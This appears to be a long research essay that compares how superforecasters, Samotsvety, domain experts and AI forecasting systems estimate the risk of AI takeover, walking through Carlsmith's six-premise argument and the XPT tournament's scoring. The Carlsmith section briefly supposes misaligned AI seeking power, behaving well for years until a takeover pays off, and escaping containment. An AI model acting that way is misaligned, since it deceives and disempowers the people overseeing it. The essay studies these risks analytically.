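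**Technical knowledge.** About five Samotsvety forecasters had some AI expertise, but it was fairly modest. Lifland had done research as an undergraduate on making AI models harder to fool and then worked at Ought, a nonprofit research lab, on applying AI to reasoning. Another member was a PhD student in machine learning. The XPT's AI experts presumably knew more, and they gave 3% for extinction and 12% for mass death. Technical knowledge might therefore explain why Samotsvety was higher than the superforecasters, but it doesn't explain why its takeover estimate was also higher than either of the experts' numbers. (The difference between takeover and mass death may explain some of that.)

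Estimating the chance of an AI takeover also requires more than technical knowledge. It requires judging how governments and armies would respond, which is closer to what superforecasters are good at. But forecasters of wars and elections can start from how often similar events have happened, and there are no past cases of AI systems more capable than people.

### How much effective altruism explains

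Six of Samotsvety's eleven forecasters were highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. Leaving them out lowers the takeover estimate from 25% to 14%, and the estimate for existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070 from 38% to 23%. If we ignore that the highest and lowest answers were dropped, the six must have averaged about 38% on takeover, compared with 14% for their colleagues, even though they had all discussed the same material.

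The XPT results show a similar pattern. According to the tournament's report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts gave higher estimates of AI risk. However, the 42% covers experts in every field, and attending one meetup is a much weaker tie to effective altruism than being highly engaged in it.

Switching to the 14% figure closes almost half the gap with the superforecasters' 0.38%, measured in percentage points. It closes only about a sixth of the gap on a log-odds scale, where a move from 0.5% to 1% is about as large as one from 20% to 33%.

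The remaining five were not fully independent of the movement either. Several became more involved after joining Samotsvety, and they had discussed the question with colleagues who were already worried. To allow for that, we can apply the full discount again, dividing their odds by about 3.7, the factor that separates their odds from those of the other six. This gives about 4%, which is still roughly twice the superforecasters' figure for mass death and ten times their figure for extinction.

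The movement doesn't seem to explain the disagreement about whether AGI is coming, either. The five gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2100, slightly above the full group's 73%, although they gave lower odds of it arriving within 20 years (26% against 32%). In the survey after the tournament, XPT superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The earlier deadline accounts for some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

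Superforecasters had a low rate of contact with the community worried about AI risk, so pressure from that community is unlikely to have influenced their estimates. But this may also mean that fewer of them had encountered the arguments for concern in their strongest form.

### Machine forecasters as another skilled group

An outsider in 2026 can also consult forecasting systems built on AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares them with superforecasters. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41%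 of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove equal accuracy, and the institute also lists several caveats.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024, made by superforecasters who worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Working alone is a serious handicap if teams really are 23% more accurate than individuals. Hatch adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions. The institute compares them using a statistical extrapolation, which it agrees becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasts and so has a stake in the outcome.

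A further problem is that forecasters can see the market price on the questions ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten the price they were given. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. On these market questions, parity may partly mean that both stayed near the same price.

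Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which people and bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. But Hatch points out that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment superforecasters, so these results don't settle the ForecastBench dispute.

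Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. By November, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, judged that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). That seems about right, so the best systems are a third skilled group with much the same kind of record as the other two.

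In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. The median was a 6% chance by 2050, and 12.3% by 2100, of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity. For nearly the same event by 2100, the XPT superforecasters gave 2.13% in 2022 and the XPT's AI experts gave 12%. Experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025, gave 5% in mid-2026.

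In odds, the machine estimate is more than six times the superforecasters' 2022 figure, and it is much closer to Samotsvety's 25%, though that number is for takeover. There are good reasons not to treat it as a tiebreaker:

- The institute chose the four models for their general capability, not their forecasting scores. They come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company is among those it named as having systems level with superforecasters.
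- Each model searches the web before it answers, as the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains. It may well read the experts' published estimates, so its agreement with them could add little, like that of Goldman's followers.
- The models disagree with each other. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Even enthusiasts hesitate to defer to AI forecasters on questions like this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two specialized systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. They gave 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports a campaign for such a treaty, didn't give up hope, because he thought the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look", since in the same essay he worries that other people will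 trust AI forecasters too little.

His reason is fair, and it applies equally to AIRO's 12.3%. The machines' records come from questions like the 297 in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, which were all due to resolve between January and May of that year. A novice who thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that human forecasters' skill carries over to AI risk has no obvious reason to give the machines better odds.

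## Second comparison: both groups read the same report on AI risk

Perhaps the two groups disagree because Samotsvety's members knew the arguments for worrying about AI better. One project came close to testing this in 2022, when Samotsvety and a group of Good Judgment's superforecasters both studied the same long report, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. He split the argument for an AI takeover into six premises and gave each a probability, so anyone who disagreed could show where.

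### The six premises

Each probability below is Carlsmith's own, and each assumes that the premises before it are true.

1. **Timelines (65%).** By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans.
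2. **Incentives (80%).** People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. **Alignment difficulty (40%).** It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures (65%).** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas.
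5. **Disempowerment (40%).** The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe (95%).** This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

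He also warned that the method can push estimates down. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. A takeover could also happen without all six being true. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

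### Where the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith

The FTX Future Fund started the Good Judgment project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed, recommending a contract of $231,000. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters (ten self-described AI experts and eleven generalists) each reviewed Carlsmith's report on their own. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their last updates in May 2023.

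*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the results. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's own figures and those of Samotsvety's Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 | Lifland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
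| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | 30% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Multiplying their final medians for those three premises gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build powerful AI that is hard to make safe, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. Once the premise about high-impact failures is included, the two estimates of the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 are similar, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith.

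They disagreed most about whether such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith put the chance at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

Carlsmith describes how people might contain the damage. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power, and most of the world has avoided human cloning. But he sees several ways containment could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from early failures. Cautious developers might lose ground to reckless ones if safe systems cost more or do less. A misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk.

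Lifland puts the chance of disempowerment at 80% partly because of an argument from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland (2022) agrees with Soares that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to defeat humanity. This argument seems to overlook that Carlsmith's threshold adds up the damage from many systems, so a long series of thefts and sabotaged networks could pass it even if no single system could defeat a government. Still, 5% is a very optimistic estimate for a world that has already failed to prevent damage on that scale.

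### AI experts and generalists with similar forecasting skill

The ten AI experts and eleven generalists make a useful comparison because all of them had earned the superforecaster title. If knowing more about AI leads good forecasters to worry more, the experts should have given higher estimates. These are the medians of their individual answers from September 2022:

| Premise | Ten AI experts | Eleven generalists |
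|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Overall, by 2070 | 0.15% | About 0.3% |

(The generalists' overall figure is approximate because three of them didn't give a single number. One answered "20% or around 0%".)

The experts' overall median was slightly lower than the generalists'. The experts thought alignment would be harder, but they were much less worried about high-impact failures. Their overall estimates ranged from zero to 15%, and three of the ten gave at least 5%. Two of the eleven generalists gave at least 5%, or three if the ambiguous answer counts as 20%.

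Ten people are too few to settle the matter. Even if half of all superforecasters with AI expertise would give at least 5%, about one in six random samples of ten would include three or fewer such people. Nobody seems to have tested the experts' knowledge, either. Still, these results make it less likely that technical knowledge explains Samotsvety's high numbers. They also suggest that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to go into the field, which would help explain why the XPT's AI experts were more worried than its superforecasters.

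### How Samotsvety reacted

Lifland expected "tons of skepticism" when Samotsvety discussed the report, but almost all the members seemed to put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or higher, and many put it at 10% or higher. He says the group didn't screen for ideology when inviting members, although it added some strong forecasters through social connections, which tilted it toward effective altruism.

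The superforecasters' individual answers allow a rough count on the same question. Multiplying each person's probabilities for the first five premises gives their chance of disempowerment, leaving out whether it would be a catastrophe. Only two of the 21 reach 5%. Three others gave at least 5% to the overall risk of catastrophe, so they should have given at least as much to disempowerment. That makes five, or six with the ambiguous answer. The difference between "almost all" and five or six of 21 is too big to put down to chance.

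But Lifland's account is much weaker evidence than a spreadsheet. He was recalling what people seemed to think after a group discussion, in which members could influence each other, while the superforecasters first answered alone. Some members may also have stayed near five percent because it was Carlsmith's published estimate, although the superforecasters saw the same number and most went far below it.

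The second comparison, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, uses both groups' answers to nearly the same question for FTX's charitable arm: how likely is an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrives by 2070? The superforecasters gave 6% in May 2023, while Samotsvety had given 38%, or 23% without its members who were already highly engaged in effective altruism. In odds, Samotsvety's full group was about ten times higher than the superforecasters, and the smaller group about five times higher. The superforecasters' question covered only catastrophes from loss of control over AGI by 2200, while Samotsvety's covered any catastrophe caused by AI and had no deadline. These differences in wording probably explain only a little of the gap, since Lifland says he gives most weight to misaligned takeovers himself.

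The groups were closer on when AGI will arrive. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, while Samotsvety put it at 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

This makes it harder to argue that superforecasters give low estimates only because they haven't seen the arguments. Suppose a novice starts at even odds on whether the low or the high estimate is nearer the truth. She thinks there was a 90% chance that the superforecasters would stay low after reading the report if the low estimate is nearer, and a 60% chance if the high one is. The result then has a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the low estimate. But Samotsvety's members are skilled forecasters too, and they were worried after reading the same report, though a colleague had expected them to be skeptical. If she gives that result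 the same weight, it has a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the high estimate, and she is back at even odds.

### The other reviewers

Open Philanthropy also asked several researchers to review the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) collects 12 public reviews, some of which, including Lifland's, Carlsmith added later. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares), with a median of about 3%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but thought 5% was much too low.

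Similar totals sometimes came from opposite views. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team both gave 2%. Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises came true. The engineer put these probabilities at 90% and 10%. An event that made one of them more worried might have hardly affected the other.

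Open Philanthropy chose these reviewers, so their median doesn't represent any wider group. But their estimates show that people can read the same report carefully and still disagree widely. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, gave it 75%. This makes the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters less surprising.

### How the question changes the answer

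The superforecasters' overall median in May 2023 was 1%, but multiplying their medians for the six premises gives 0.2%. Both figures are correct, because the median of a group's overall probabilities can differ from the product of its medians for each premise. For example, three people might judge two premises, with one giving them 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 50% each. Their overall probabilities are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median is 9%. But the median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%.

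The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the overall median. In September 2022, when the superforecasters were working alone, the product of their medians was 0.9% and their overall median was 0.3%. By May 2023, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall median had risen to 1%. The new participants may account for some of this change. Still, someone looking for the superforecasters' estimate for 2070 could have taken any of these four figures from the same project.

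Good Judgment asked its forecasters whether splitting the question into steps had biased their answers. In about a dozen of the 21 original reviews, the overall estimate roughly matches the product of the reviewer's probabilities for the premises, so many reviewers may simply have multiplied them. Two AI experts gave overall estimates much higher than the product of their probabilities (5% versus 0.007%, and 15% versus 0.4%).

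These two could be examples of the bias that Carlsmith described, or they may simply have overlooked the instruction to assume that the earlier premises were true. The first gave 7% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 6% for catastrophe, which fits an overall estimate of 5% quite well if the forecaster meant these as plain probabilities. The second expert's answers follow a similar pattern. If others made the same mistake, the superforecasters' low medians for disempowerment and catastrophe partly reflect confusion about the question.

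Lifland objected to the framing for another reason. He thought the premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will take over. But to be safe, humanity has to reach a point where no developer releases such a system, which is much harder when many developers can build one. Carlsmith agreed that this matters, though he thought Lifland's proposal to start from good outcomes was too broad for his report. The objection is a good one, but it can't explain why two groups that read the same premises reacted so differently.

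The superforecasters' 6% chance of a catastrophe given AGI by 2070 is compatible with their much lower 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, which implies a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and a catastrophe follows by 2200. More than half of that risk would come after 2070, which is plausible if AGI might not arrive until the 2060s.

Their 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with the XPT, whose superforecasters gave 13% in the post-tournament survey. The two groups were different people answering some months apart, but a gap this large on timing still suggests that superforecasters don't share a settled view of AI.

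### Whether Carlsmith should have moved further

Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his own view after seeing the superforecasters' results, but he gave several reasons for not moving far toward their numbers.

The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded Carlsmith much. This is a fair reason for someone who can judge the arguments, but he pointed out a weakness in it. Good forecasters may owe much of their advantage to how much weight they give each consideration, which is hard to put in writing, so a forecaster could have a well-judged 5% for disempowerment and only an ordinary written explanation for it.

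He was also unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies just as much to Samotsvety, so it isn't a reason to prefer either group.

Carlsmith added that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. This justifies a small update, but not leaving his estimate unchanged. Suppose he had been 80% confident that the superforecasters would give a lower estimate than his. Before he saw the results, his possible increases and decreases, weighted by their probabilities, should have cancelled out, because otherwise he should already have changed his estimate. A decrease was four times as likely as an increase, so it should be a quarter of the size. If a higher estimate from the superforecasters would have raised his by 4 percentage points, their lower one should have reduced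 it by 1. Carlsmith accepted the principle and said he would probably have thought a lower estimate more likely.

His last reason concerned the catastrophe premise, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and he gave 95%. Whether it would be terrible for AI systems to take control permanently depends partly on what one values and on what those systems would be like. Carlsmith considered this largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer. He is right that a good record of forecasting elections and wars is little evidence of good judgment on this question. But the premise accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises their multiplied estimate from 0.2% to 0.5%, a tenth of his 5%.

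Most of the remaining gap comes from the disempowerment premise, which concerns whether governments and companies could stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage. This is closer to ordinary geopolitical forecasting than the technical question of how hard alignment is. A novice therefore has some reason to prefer the superforecasters' judgment on this premise to Carlsmith's, because their reputation rests on scored forecasts and his on careful analysis. That isn't a reason to prefer them to Samotsvety. Lifland, who says no superforecaster outscored him on INFER, gave disempowerment 80%, while the superforecasters gave it 5%.

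## Third comparison: scoring the 2022 tournament in two ways

The XPT's organizers could measure each participant's skill in two ways and compare it with that person's estimates of risk. As soon as the tournament ended, they could check how well participants had predicted each other's forecasts. They had to wait until 2025 to measure accuracy on short-run questions. If skilled participants were clearly more or less worried about AI than the others, an outsider would have a reason to prefer one group without following any of the arguments.

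### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions whose answers nobody will know in time. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might lead people toward the truth. If each forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating.

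Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these answers is stable if all three choose it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they can match her only by doing it too, so 500 million is the only stable answer.

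The example assumes that everyone who works hard on the question expects others who do the same to reach the same answer. This assumption is reasonable for many questions, but much less so for AI risk, where careful people disagree widely.

The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. A forecaster's best answer is a weighted average:

Forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) ÷ (α + π)

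Here α is how much she cares about being right and π is how much she cares about the prize. In the model, each person's research gives an estimate that is too high or too low at random, and more effort makes the errors smaller. She has no reason to expect the others' estimates to be higher or lower than hers, so her own estimate is her best guess for both terms and she reports it honestly.

A forecaster who thinks the others are wrong has a reason to move her answer toward what she expects them to say. Suppose she believes the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best answer is then 4.8%. Karger and colleagues reply that assuming bias in others is a poor strategy when they have strong track records. Asking for people's own forecasts separately from their predictions of others, as the XPT did, also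 reduces the problem.

A bias that everyone shares is harder to deal with. If everyone's research pointed to an estimate 10 percentage points too low, they would all report low numbers, predict each other's estimates well and earn good scores.

The paper also considers private information. A forecaster might ignore a useful article in an uncommon language because she expects nobody else to find it. But if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning applies only to facts that people will accept once they see them, so it doesn't help with an argument that the other team will read and reject, even if the argument is correct.

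### Whether it produces accurate forecasts

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. They asked members of the public ten questions about topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices on June 30. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to the people who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

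The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better. (The control group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters pull up its average.)

| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
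| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on the main measure, which used only people's central forecasts (p = 0.40). It did slightly worse on the secondary measure, which also used their high and low forecasts (p = 0.03). The reciprocal and Brier groups both clearly beat the control group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people to make accurate short-run forecasts. It is weaker evidence that the people who best predict others' forecasts are the most accurate, because the experiment compared groups with different incentives. The questions were also much easier to agree on. Anyone forecasting next month's oil price can start from today's price, but there is no similar starting point for the probability of human extinction.

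### The best predictors of others gave lower estimates

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that XPT participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. Hadshar cited this result in support of the superforecasters' low AI estimates. But the result isn't specific to AI, and participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so it may reflect a general difference between optimists and pessimists.

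One objection is that reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing the consensus, whether or not it is right. It could also make worried people look less skilled than they are. Suppose the median estimate is 1%, and everyone guesses that the median is halfway between their own estimate and the true median. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% will guess 0.55% and miss by less than half a percentage point. Someone at 20% will guess 10.5% and miss by 9.5 points. Both make the same mistake, but the worried forecaster gets a much worse score because an estimate can be much further above 1% than below it.

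A decent reply is that a worried participant could have given 20% as her own estimate and predicted 1% for everyone else. If she didn't do so after months of discussion, she may have misunderstood how other careful people were thinking. That would be a weakness in a forecaster, especially on a question that depends on how people will react to dangerous AI.

Another reply is that many of the other participants were excellent forecasters, so being close to their views is a sign of good judgment. This is usually sensible, but it is circular when the question is whether to trust those same forecasters. Superforecasters made up about half of the participants, so an outsider who treats closeness to their views as skill, and then trusts their views because of that skill, has learned very little.

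The 2023 result is still weak evidence for the low estimate of AI risk. Suppose an outsider thinks the result had an 85% chance of appearing if the low estimate is nearer the truth, and a 70% chance if the high one is. The Bayes factor is about 1.2, which would raise her confidence in the low estimate from 50% to 55%.

### How Alexander and Karger weighed the groups

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the XPT results in July 2023, he lowered it to 20–25%. This is equivalent to treating the tournament as evidence against his view with a Bayes factor of 1.5 to 2.

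Alexander didn't think bad incentives or foolish forecasters could explain the low numbers. Most of the prize money rewarded things other than predicting extinction, and both groups gave sensible answers on questions with plenty of historical data. An account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament, kept Alexander from moving further, because the objections it described didn't impress him. McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. One thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand causality, until McCluskey pointed him to existing work on the subject.

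Alexander's reasoning is hard for an outsider to borrow, because it depends on being able to tell that the arguments were bad. McCluskey also saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. But Alexander gave some evidence that anyone could check:

- Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. A leak suggested that OpenAI had already spent $63 million on training GPT-4.
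- Superforecasters expected an AI to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, in 2060. The experts expected it in 2045. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close.

He joked that he was following the tournament's example by refusing to move all the way to its numbers, since few participants had changed their minds.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial exception in Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. During the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger thought the experts might have been persuaded, but they might also have been responding to news at the time about growing attention to AI safety.

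When Luisa Rodriguez asked which group people should trust more, Karger declined to choose. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, he said, but mostly in ordinary times, and experts may be better placed to see what is coming if AI is changing quickly. He also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts. Researchers know very little about whether people can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, because events that unlikely almost never happen.

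The institute's survey of the public suggests that this is a serious problem. According to a comment on its announcement, people gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it on them.

Both samples may also have been unusual. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may have stayed out because they were too busy trying to reduce those risks. About half of the experts who started the tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. It's hard to say how these effects changed the gap.

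Karger advised trying both groups' numbers in any decision and being less confident in the decision if they lead to different answers. He expected the coming accuracy results to be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts ahead on others, possibly including those about AI.

### Scores on 38 resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and it was not statistically significant.

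Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

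The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The scores are therefore a poor test of skill at forecasting sudden change.

The two groups tied overall, but the size of their errors differed by topic. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

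### Why accuracy revealed so little about risk

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament had too few participants to detect a weak correlation reliably. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. A true correlation would have to be about 0.21 to have an 80% chance of being detected, or about 0.30 among the 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

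Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill. If half of the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.30 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.21. So the tournament could easily have missed a modest relationship, positive or negative.

Even a relationship of that size would explain little of the gap between Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. If one standard deviation in participants' AI risk estimates corresponds to a factor of ten, then with a correlation of −0.30, someone one standard deviation more skilled than average would give an estimate about half as high as someone of average skill. At that rate, closing the gap would take about six standard deviations of extra skill, far more than any plausible difference between the two groups.

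A simpler reason to expect correlations near zero is that people who give similar answers get similar scores, whoever is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute had already found surprisingly high agreement on 45 short-run questions between the participants who were most and least concerned about AI. Karger had also anticipated this problem, and compared it to forecasting either a flat line or an exponential curve, which are hard to tell apart near the start.

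The near-zero correlations therefore have a Bayes factor close to 1. However, they weaken the 2023 result about reciprocal scoring. If predicting others and predicting events measured the same skill about equally well, scores on both should correlate similarly with risk estimates. Only reciprocal scores correlate with them, which makes it more likely that those scores partly measured how close people were to the consensus.

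Evidence from outside the tournament points weakly the other way. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all stood out in Alexander's forecasting contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that shared community ties could explain both the contest results and the higher estimates.

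### What the AI questions add

The AI questions separated the groups more clearly. Three were about AI models' scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

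| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio in favor of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favor of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65. That would be enough to take someone from even odds to more than 98% confidence in the experts' view.

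But the four questions are far from independent, because all the results depended largely on whether AI models improved quickly after 2022. Forecasters would have done well or badly on all four depending on whether they correctly expected fast progress.

To see how much this matters, suppose progress could be either fast or slow, and each of the four results had a 90% chance if it was fast and a 2% chance if it was slow. To match the groups' average forecasts on these questions (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters), the experts must have given fast progress a probability of about 26% and the superforecasters about 9%. The chance of all four results is then about 17% on the experts' view and 6% on the superforecasters', a ratio of about 3. The first result already made it clear that progress was fast, so the other three added almost nothing.

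This example is a little extreme, since skill at mathematics and at reading long texts could have improved at different rates. If the four questions counted as one and a half independent questions, the ratio would be a bit under 5, which is still much closer to 3 than to 65.

The climate results are a reason to go lower. Experts may expect too much progress in their own fields. If so, they would beat the superforecasters whenever a technology moved unexpectedly fast, as AI happened to, and lose to them whenever it moved slowly, without understanding it any better. According to a passage from the tournament's report that Alexander quotes, the groups also disagreed little or not at all about scores on the same three tests in 2030, so their views of AI progress may have differed less than the table suggests.

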